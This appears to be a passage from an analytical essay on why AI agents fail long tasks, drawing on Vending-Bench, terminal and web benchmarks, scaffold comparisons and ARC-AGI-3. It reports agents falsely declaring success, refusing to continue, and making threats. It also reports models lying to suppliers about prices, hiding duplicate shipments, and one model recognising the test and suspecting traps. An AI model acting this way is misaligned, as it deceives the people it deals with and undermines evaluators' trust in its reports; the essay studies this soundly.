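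In Peng and colleagues' invented example, an agent has an 80% chance of making each of four independent repairs. Multiplying gives 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes all four 41% of the time, there is nothing left for a special long-task weakness to explain. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the shortfall needs another explanation. They measure this by what they call the horizon residual:

Residual = ln(predicted success / actual success)

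In the example, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.4. A residual of zero means performance on the stages accurately predicts performance on the whole task. A negative residual means the agent does better than its stages predict, perhaps because it goes back and repairs earlier work.

Nobody appears to have run the full test. Peng and colleagues report no measurements of their own and found no earlier study that includes every part of their method. The closest evidence they cite comes from two software maintenance benchmarks. In ChainSWE, agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. They fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to work with their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs the same agents could fix from correct code. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of a software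 project, but the best score for working through a project continuously was 38%.

These large differences rule out the idea that each step is independent of earlier ones, but they don't establish a positive residual. The prediction applies to agents that have made no mistakes so far, whereas the 36.5% includes bugs that agents attempted after failing to fix an earlier one. An agent whose earlier fixes were all correct might do nearly as well on the next bug as it would starting from the benchmark's own correct code. If so, its success rates on the separate stages would explain its failures, with each early failure causing several later ones.

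Even a clear residual would not show what caused it. Starting an agent at a given stage tells it what to do next, so a shortfall on the whole task could come from poor planning, a cluttered history, or code that the agent had damaged earlier. Peng and colleagues suggest changing one of these at a time, for instance by clearing the history while leaving the code alone. They also recommend trusting a residual only if it has the same sign under several reasonable divisions of the task, because the result depends on how researchers divide it.

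### Choices whose results come much later

Treating p as the same at every step ignores that some decisions are much harder than others. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on forks in long tasks, where they must choose how to continue. They were less accurate when the choice affected work much further ahead. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest hardly helped, changing GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. Both models already reasoned longest on the forks with the lowest accuracy, so they may have detected that those were difficult. Reasoning probably helped more with the running totals because the prompt contained everything the model needed, whereas the information that would settle the choice at these forks may not appear until later.

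Small errors can explain why agents do worse on longer tasks even when no step is harder, and why modest gains in accuracy have so quickly increased the length of tasks agents can complete. They explain poorly why agents fail some tasks on every run, and why they fail some short tasks at OpenAI. Predicting failure on long tasks from the error rate on single steps is too simple, because that rate depends on what has already gone wrong and how much of it the agent repairs.

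The reliability explanation is much stronger if reliability includes noticing and fixing mistakes. But it is then harder to distinguish from the claim that models lack agency, because Chai and Railton count planning and self-monitoring as part of agency. An agent that makes few errors but never notices them would be reliable on short tasks but, on their account, weak in self-monitoring, which agency requires.

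## What goes wrong when a long task fails?

In many failed runs, the agent could do every step of the task. It failed because it lost track of what it had done, kept trying something that didn't work, or stopped too soon. In early 2025, some agents abandoned a simple simulated business after one small mistake. The best models of late 2026 can run the same kind of business for a simulated year, though they earn much less than a skilled person probably would.

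### Six kinds of failure

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* includes step-by-step records of agents failing at tasks on websites. One agent made a mistake in a single step when it had to count customer reviews and instead gave the number of rows in a report, 126. Another lost track of what it had done. It added laundry detergent to a wish list, confirmed that it was there, and then set out to add it again. A third tried to open a page at a dead address, noted the error, and tried the same address twice more. Agents also forget or drift from their goal, stop early, and report success on unfinished work.

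Each kind of failure suggests that the agent lacks something different. In the table, self-monitoring means checking one's own work and changing course when it goes wrong. Commitment means continuing to pursue a goal despite setbacks and distractions.

| Failure | What the agent seems to lack | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong local step | Knowledge | An ambiguous instruction |
| Losing track of the state of the work | Memory | Never having checked the state |
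| Forgetting or drifting from the goal | Memory or commitment | A subgoal that came to seem more urgent |
| Repeating a failed action | Self-monitoring | Having no better idea |
| Stopping early | Commitment | A false belief that the task is finished or impossible |
| Declaring success falsely | Self-monitoring | A requirement the agent could not have known about |

One run can fit several categories of failure. An agent on a shopping site had to find the total of the latest cancelled order, among other things. Twice it opened the orders page but left for the video games section without reading the total. By step 32 it had written down the right total, $365.42, but it went back to the video games before reporting it and was still there when it reached the 60-step limit. The agent had the answer, so a lack of knowledge did not cause the failure. The researchers classify this as an accumulation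 of earlier errors, but it could equally count as bad planning or poor self-monitoring.

### Breakdowns at a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) combines easy tasks into one long job. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds wholesalers online, orders stock by email and chooses prices, while a second agent does the physical work, such as filling the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week.

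Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. The model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history as input, but it could save and search any number of notes.

| Model | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
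| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |

The one person who tried the job finished with $844. Sonnet averaged more than twice that. In its best run it tracked daily sales and found that it sold more at weekends, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, so a model's average result is a poor predictor of its next run.

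Most breakdowns started in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent asked a second agent to fill the machine. Deliveries could come later in the day, so the goods had not arrived yet and the second agent reported an error. A person could have checked again the next day, but the agents treated the missing goods as a crisis.

In its shortest run, Sonnet wrongly assumed that the business would end after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days without paying the fee. It announced that it was closing, found that the $2 charges continued, and wrote to the FBI to report them as theft. It then refused every prompt to carry on. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats over goods that the supplier had in fact delivered, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its tool calls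 as ordinary text, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages.

Sonnet refused to continue because it wrongly concluded that the business had closed, not because it had lost commitment to the task. If the business really had closed, there would have been no reason to continue. The more basic failure was in self-monitoring, since Sonnet could have checked its storeroom at any point in the hundreds of messages that followed. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up. Much later it noticed the date on an old email, tried again to fill the machine and made some sales, so it had evidently been able to do the job all along.

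Backlund and Petersson also asked whether the models failed because their input had become too long. If so, sales should have stopped at about the time the visible history reached its limit. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that point, while Haiku stopped 24 days before it. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see 60,000 tokens of history than when it could see 10,000, which also suggests that the breakdowns were not simply due to lack of space.

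This is good evidence against long input as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out forgetting. Once the visible history is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and an agent might not need a supplier's address until weeks after it was pushed out. The transcripts are better evidence than the correlation because they show agents misreading a delivery date in an email received only days earlier.

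### A simulated year without a breakdown

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, describes a harder version of the test. A run now lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end.

The best models no longer break down. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of getting worse. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Less capable models could still fail almost completely. Grok 4.3 had finished with $35, less than a tenth of its starting money.

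The models are only part of the reason for the change. Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders, and told them more clearly how it would score them. Both changes should make it easier to stay on task, so comparing the two versions can't show how much the models themselves improved.

Most of the remaining weaknesses are in business skills. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with $16,484, while Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th with $9,628, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. Fable's orders were too small to get wholesale prices, and its weak bargaining led it to pay about 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things.

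Fable had also recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customer complaints were part of the test. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. Fable's suspicion still makes the score harder to interpret, because a model that doubts its customers exist may behave differently from one trying to run a real business.

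Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Gemini's score is 26% of that. The $63,000 was calculated, not earned by a person doing the job, but the difference is too large to ignore. An agent can evidently stay on course for a year and still be mediocre at running the business.

Andon Labs has since had agents run real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies, with $1,000 per company and no human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for all 15 companies and a total of 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude's companies. These results are poor, but a person's new business would probably also lose money in its first three days, so the losses are little help in judging whether the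 agents did worse than people would have.

### Unfinished work on long computer tasks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 46 tasks that, unlike running a vending business, have to be finished. They include repairing a robot's mapping software, auditing climate data and reproducing published experiments, all by typing commands into a computer. A program checks each part of a task, and a run's score is the weighted average of its scores on the parts, from 0 to 1. A run passes if it scores at least 0.95.

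The researchers tested 17 models, using the same scaffold for all except GPT-5.3 Codex, which used OpenAI's own. Grok 4.5 passed the most tasks (28.3%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (15.2% each). The average was 6.4%. The test included no Claude or GPT-6 generation models, so these figures don't show the best that agents could do in late 2026. The researchers also adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the low scores are partly by design.

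Partial-credit scores show that most failed runs made some progress. Of 782 runs, 50 passed, 241 achieved almost nothing (a score below 0.05), and the other 491 fell in between. Ninety runs were near misses, scoring between 0.75 and 0.95, which is almost twice the number that passed. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but had five near misses.

Li and colleagues found that in 79% of failed runs the agent was still working when its 90 minutes ran out. In 19% it stopped by itself, and the rest were technical faults. (These shares cover 660 failed runs, although the totals imply 732.) They conclude that agents can take many correct actions in sequence but can't reliably turn them into a finished product in the time available. They suggest that less redundant exploration, better state tracking and avoiding repeated checks would help agents more than better reasoning on single steps.

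This diagnosis is plausible, but the time limit complicates it. A run can time out because the agent wasted effort or because the model generates text slowly, and only wasted effort is a failure of planning. More time might not have helped much, since timed-out runs had average scores of 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. Tencent's Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task, well over the stated limit, and passed only one task. But Hy3 is a weaker model than Grok 4.5, so its result doesn't show what the best agents would do with three hours.

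Agents ended 124 runs themselves, and 14 of those runs scored at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these 14 "false finishes" and attribute them to weak self-checking. Half of them came from a single legal task, on which seven different models stopped with scores from 0.80 to 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Because the models stopped at nearly the same point, the task itself may be part of the reason. Most of the marks depend on hidden tests, so an agent can pass every check it can see and have no obvious sign of a problem. A careful professional would still have used the remaining time to look for problems.

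### Where success collapses

HORIZON, the benchmark introduced in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tests at what length agents start to fail. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench can't show this because it doesn't vary the length of a task. HORIZON lengthens short tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks into one. The study collected more than 3,100 runs in four environments: websites, an operating system, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Its main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which were no longer leading models by 2026.

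In every environment, success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length. Agents on websites reached that point after very few additions, while those working with databases or the operating system could handle more. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as tasks got longer, and Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. These percentages appear to come from nine tasks per level, each run three times, so they are rough.

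If the second level doubled the work and each half carried the same independent risk, GPT-5-mini should have succeeded about 86% of the time. Its actual success rate was less than half that. However, the agent wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it couldn't see a block fall and adjust. The drop therefore reflects the difficulty of writing a longer plan and can't be due to losing track during a long run.

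Task selection may also exaggerate the drop on websites and in the operating system. The researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had passed every time in a baseline run. Some of those passes were probably lucky, so success would have fallen a little on a second attempt even at the original task length.

The researchers defined seven causes of failure and had a language model sort the failed runs by cause. Environment problems, misread instructions, planning errors and accumulated earlier errors made up 72.5% of failures, and limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions made up the other 27.5%. The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone won't fix them.

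The classification of failures is uncertain. Two experts classified the same 40 runs and had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The language model scored 0.84 against one human, higher than the two experts scored with each other, so it may have matched that person's way of applying the categories better than it identified the true causes. The categories also overlap, as the run with the cancelled order shows, so small differences between their shares mean little.

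### Forgetting a goal and drifting from it

In their survey of research on long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with one developing picture of the goal and the plan. Goal drift is a gradual loss of that consistency. It is hard to identify in a transcript because an agent that has forgotten an instruction may act just like one that has taken up a different aim.

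It helps to check whether the instruction was still in the text the model received. HORIZON's categories make this distinction. "Memory limitation" means that the scaffold had cut or summarised the instruction away, and "catastrophic forgetting" means that it was still there but no longer affected what the agent did. (In machine learning, the second term usually means that training on something new has erased an old skill.)

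*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes an email agent whose first instruction was never to answer messages from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of routine correspondence, it answered a polite enquiry from outside. The instruction was still in its context, so extra storage would not have prevented the mistake. The agent may have changed its goal, or the instruction may have had less influence as other text accumulated. Repeating the instruction late in the run would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent then obeyed, the instruction had probably just lost influence.

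The original Vending-Bench is a rough test of drift, because the agent has one stated goal and thousands of chances to stray from it. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, sales were poor because the model hadn't understood how to stock the machine. It attributed the poor sales to the location, and began looking into permits for a new site and meeting vendors about other kinds of business. It was still trying to make money, so its plan had drifted more than its goal.

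Backlund and Petersson also reduced the pressure on GPT-4o mini by removing the $2 daily fee, which should have made the business easier to run. Sales did not rise, and the model seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. This is weak evidence, since there were five runs per condition and results varied a lot between runs, but it suggests that the goal alone was not enough to keep the model working.

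By contrast, the newest models on Vending-Bench 2 pursue profit steadily but sometimes dishonestly, breaking rules that most people would take for granted. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these are not lapses of memory.

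### Failures that would suggest a lack of agency

If models had intelligence but no capacity for agency, they should sometimes fail at a task even though they know how to do each step, remember the task and understand the situation correctly. They might sit idle, give up with money and time left, or switch to something else.

A few runs come close to showing a model that knew what to do but didn't do it. GPT-4o mini had a business to run but waited from day to day, and the shopping agent had the cancelled order's total but didn't report it. Sonnet's letter to the FBI is a weaker example than it seems, because Sonnet acted energetically on a false belief.

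Such failures seem to be a minority, at least on computer tasks. In Li and colleagues' results, agents ended 19% of the failed runs themselves. Excluding false finishes, agents stopped with a larger part of the work undone in 110 runs, or one in six failures. Kimi K2.6 stood out, having completed only 11% of the work on average when it stopped early. Some of these agents may have given up, while others may have misjudged how much work remained. One in six is therefore probably an upper bound on quitting in that benchmark, although it would not include an agent that wasted its time until it reached the limit.

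HORIZON can't provide a second estimate because none of its seven categories is for giving up. It classifies premature stopping as a planning error or a false assumption, so its totals wouldn't show how common a lack of commitment was.

Failures of self-monitoring, such as the unchecked storeroom and the dead web address, appear much more often in the transcripts. Whether they are evidence against agency depends on the account of agency. In most of these failures the agent had misunderstood its situation, so they don't support the view that the model understands its situation perfectly and lacks only the will to act.

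A recent case from the real businesses is hard to classify. GPT-6.2 Astra finished first by losing the least money, an average of $89 per company. Faisal reports that it spent only $65 per company on advertising and sold nothing. This could be passivity caused by a lack of agency, but spending little was also the best way to avoid a loss over 77 hours.

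## How much depends on the software around the model?

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions, with a scaffold (the software around the model) adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard scaffold, it scored 70.3% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). But when METR replaced its own scaffolds with commercial ones, the length of software task that models could finish hardly changed. Scaffolds seem to matter most when they withhold something the model needs, such as its own earlier reasoning.

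### The parts of a scaffold

Besides the loop that passes actions and results back and forth, most scaffolds have some of the parts below. Each part targets a common failure on long tasks but can also cause failures of its own.

| Part | What it does | Failure it targets | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Let the model search, calculate, run code and edit files | Wrong steps that come from guessing | A careless script uses up a limited resource |
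| Context management | Shortens the history when it grows too long | Losing track of the state of the work | It cuts something the model needs later |
| Stored memory | Keeps notes or logs outside the model's input | Forgetting the goal or an earlier result | A wrong note misleads every later step |
| Planning routines | Have the model list steps and tick them off | Drifting from the goal, stopping early | The model sticks to a bad plan |
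| Checking routines | Run tests or have a second model review the work | Repeating a failed action, declaring success falsely | The reviewer misses the same errors |
| Teams of agents | Divide the work or compare several attempts | Getting stuck on one approach | Agents build on each other's mistakes |

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes two such backfires. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step. It submitted the solution anyway, perhaps because it had already ticked off the earlier steps. In another task, the model could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, it used most of its queries in an automated script that failed to print the results, so it got no information from them.

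### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

A model that can take in more text will not necessarily manage longer tasks. Chen and colleagues separate three properties that people often confuse. Task length is the number of decisions a task takes. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Memory is a property of the whole system, and depends on whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

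A task can require a long context, long-term memory or many dependent steps without requiring the other two. Answering a single question about a 500-page contract takes a long context but few steps. A travel assistant needs long-term memory to recall a customer's favourite airline from one booking to the next, even if every booking is short. A game of chess takes many dependent moves but little context or memory, because the current position contains nearly all the information a player needs.

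Memory can also depend on a simple design choice. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research prototype called Ark, which keeps a list of the tool it used, the arguments it passed and the output from each pass through its loop. Ark holds this list only while the program is running, so every run starts with an empty memory. Saving the list to disk would let it resume an interrupted task, with no change to the language model.

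### METR's comparisons

To measure what a scaffold contributes, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only the software. METR did this when it moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on its original tasks with each.

| Model | Horizon on Vivaria | Horizon on Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
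| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

METR also compared each model's scores task by task. Only GPT-4o's and o3's scores differed significantly between Vivaria and Inspect, and both models did better on Vivaria. The one-third rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon may therefore be noise. o3's disadvantage on Inspect disappeared on METR's newer suite of tasks. The largest change in the table is equivalent to about two months of progress at the recent rate of growth.

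Vivaria and Inspect may have been too similar for a comparison between them to reveal much about the software's effect. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in real-world work came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's setup is almost certainly worse than either. METR tested this in February 2026 by comparing the two products with its own scaffolds.

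One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a plain loop in which the model acts and reads the result. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated action. Codex is a plain loop with a more sophisticated file editor, while Claude Code lets the main agent start helpers that search code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, and their developers optimised them for their own models.

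Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the software METR compared it with. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed its time horizon.

The test may have been slightly unfair to the products, since people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to accept. METR also thinks that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could improve results moderately. But products tuned for particular models did not easily beat METR's general scaffolds, which suggests that the scaffold is not the main limit on these tasks.

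### ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 give a very different result. At each turn the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and it must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score reflects both whether the agent finishes and how efficiently it learns, which is measured by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline. A score of 70% therefore does not mean that the agent completed 70% of the games. People can solve every game, but the best of the leading models scored 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

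Some of that failure came from the software. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI, examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in July. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids, though a game can take hundreds of moves.

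OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises old history instead of deleting it. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues got much better results from the same model with a scaffold called Schema (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Schema has the model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and revise it when they don't match. The model then uses the program to plan its moves.

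| Model | Games | Software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning kept, old history summarised | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Schema | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 99.9% |

Schema's score has two advantages over the others. If Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better result. Designers can also study the public games while building a scaffold. These advantages probably account for some, but not most, of the rise from 38% to 95%.

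The GPT-6 Astra scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and tested the model in both setups at six levels of reasoning. In the standard setup, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while in the adapted one it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. Astra with reasoning turned off in the adapted setup beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard one by 34 points, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Longer reasoning apparently helped mostly by making up for lost memory.

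In the standard setup, Astra unexpectedly scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, twice its score at low effort. Perhaps a model with no private reasoning writes more of its working in its visible notes, which this setup keeps.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should test its models with the settings it uses to train and deploy them. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup allows fair comparisons between companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games by choosing its own notes. The adapted score is a better guide to what a customer's agent could do, while the standard score better shows whether a model can tell what it will need to remember.

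Models have improved quickly at the standard version too. The best score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September. Faisal reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest standard score by early December. But the software still makes a big difference to some models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% in an adapted one.

### Why the two sets of results differ

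The scaffolds METR compared probably all kept enough of the history for the model to continue its work. In programming tasks, an agent that has forgotten what it did can also read the half-finished code and run the tests. In ARC-AGI-3, the screen shows only the current position, so the agent must remember whatever it has learned about the rules.

If this is right, a scaffold helps a great deal until it preserves what the model has learned, and further components add little. Several results from ARC-AGI-3 fit this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes an early scaffold from Duke University that let a model search its past actions with Python code. With this scaffold, the model solved all three games then public in about as many actions as people took. *PRO-LONG* (2026), by Alexis Fox and colleagues, adds a searchable log of the whole history to a basic coding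 agent. The resulting agent scored within two to four points of the strongest earlier scaffolds while using between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens. ARC Prize (2026) found that one entry in a contest for ARC-AGI-3 agents did best with all its extra components turned off.

The form of the memory matters as well as the amount. The first agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised its experience in prose, compressing 2,416 entries into 106, but it couldn't test a prose rule by running it against the record of the game. Later agents stored their rules as scripts, so they could tell a rule was wrong when the script's output didn't match what happened. Overlooking evidence of their own mistakes is one of agents' main weaknesses in failed long tasks, and this kind of scaffold helps with it.

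### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A large team of agents can sustain work that would take a single agent far too long. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours.

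If every agent ran the whole time, together they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century of work for a single agent. But no agent had to stay on task for more than 88 hours.

Running many agents can also make up for the unreliability of each one. Suppose an agent has only a 0.1% chance of finding a hard step in a proof. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Each extra agent raises the chance of success, unlike each extra step in a single agent's long task, which adds another chance to fail.

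Running thousands of copies of an agent works only if something can pick the one right answer out of thousands of wrong ones. A program can do that for a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for a chart or a business plan. The agents also have to fail for different reasons. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every run, and on tasks like those, thousands of copies might all fail in the same way.

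The Navier–Stokes run did not hold the model fixed and vary the organisation, so it can't show how much the team added. The origin of the approach is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

### Is the agent the model or the whole system?

If a scaffold supplies the memory and the planning routine, it is unclear how much the model and the scaffold each contributed to finishing a task. Engineers draw the boundary between an agent and the software around it in different places. Chen and colleagues, for instance, use "agent" only for the model and the method that turns its outputs into actions.

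The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised a similar question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind.

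Even if performance depends on the scaffold, the model can still be seen as the agent and the scaffold as its notebook, since the model decides what to write in it and what to do next. GPT-6 Astra's play is good evidence for this view. In the standard setup, it chose what to record in its notes and invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans. When ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, where it could write code, it created much of the planning and checking software itself. For one game, it built a maze solver, then added programs for combat and patrol movements and another to check its predictions against the game.

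The comparison with Otto fails when we take the notebook away. Otto would still want to see the museum and could ask somebody for directions. A language model without a scaffold produces its reply, stops, and carries nothing over to the next call.

One reason to count the whole system as the agent is that, in a project lasting weeks, the goal survives between calls only because the scaffold stores it. Engineers could swap in a different model halfway through, and it could continue from the stored notes. Chai and Railton's capacities for agency include planning and learning from results, which a system can have even if no single part does. GPT-5.6 Sol became much better at learning a game over many moves once the software stopped discarding its reasoning, although the model itself was the same.

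One difficulty for this view is deciding where the system ends, since the model also depends on a power supply. Clark and Chalmers propose that something outside the head counts as part of a mind if we would call it thinking or remembering had it happened inside the head. By this test, the system includes stored notes and summaries but not the power supply.

Some of the agency may belong to the designers. Schema's designers decided that the model should turn its beliefs into a program and test them. A model that checks its work because the scaffold requires it may not have chosen to do so. *Transforming Agency* requires an agent to sustain itself, set its own norms, and be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. Language models partly fail this last condition too. A scaffold might help them meet it by letting the system act repeatedly without a new request from a person, but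 people still build the system and give it its goal.

*Transforming Agency* concludes that language models change human agency. It calls some of this changed agency "midtended", meaning that the technology comes closer than earlier tools did to helping form a person's intentions. The term fits someone who works out a plan in conversation with a model better than it fits 10,000 agents working for 88 hours.

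The designers' role does not by itself show that the system lacks agency. An employee who is given a goal, a checklist and a filing system is still an agent, and the employer may still be responsible for what the employee does. In the same way, calling an AI system an agent would not excuse the company that built it, as Timaite and Castelle feared it would.

It makes most sense to treat the whole system as the agent when explaining why a long task succeeded or failed, because changing either the model or the software can change the result. The credit can't always be divided between them. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 82 points, but it would score nothing without a model. As models improve, more of the system's planning and self-monitoring comes from the model. For example, a model that keeps good notes and writes its own checking programs needs less from its designers.

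## How much depends on what the models were trained to do?

Models began to improve faster at mathematics and programming around the time developers started rewarding them for completing tasks in those fields. They are still weak at work that nobody can mark quickly. This pattern supports the view that the gap reflects what models were trained to do, but other things changed in the same months, and a model can be good at tasks it has practised without having a general ability to pursue goals.

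### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word of text that people wrote. Knowing mathematics helps it predict the next line of a proof, so this stage teaches a lot of mathematics. It probably teaches less about how to carry out a long task, because people seldom write that down. A published program doesn't show the two days its author spent on a design that failed. Public records of software changes are a partial exception, though they often leave out why someone gave up on an approach.

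A model in pretraining also never has to continue from its own output. If it predicts a word wrongly, it still receives the correct text before it predicts the next one. An agent has to continue from whatever it just did. This difference may partly explain why the non-reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested got worse once their history contained their own mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks the result of each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. The model learns from its own work, including its mistakes and repairs.

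### How a reward at the end changes a choice at the start

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts to fix a bug in a program. In 200 of them it begins by reproducing the bug, and 120 of those (60%) succeed. In the other 800 it starts editing straight away, and 240 (30%) succeed. The agent therefore begins by reproducing the bug in a third of the 360 successful attempts, but in only a fifth of all attempts.

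If developers train the model to imitate its successes, it will reproduce the bug about a third of the time in the next round. If the two success rates stay the same, further rounds go like this:

| Round | Attempts that begin by reproducing the bug | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 54% |

Each round multiplies the odds of the better choice by the ratio of the two success rates, which here is 2:

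New odds = old odds × (success rate with the choice / success rate without it)

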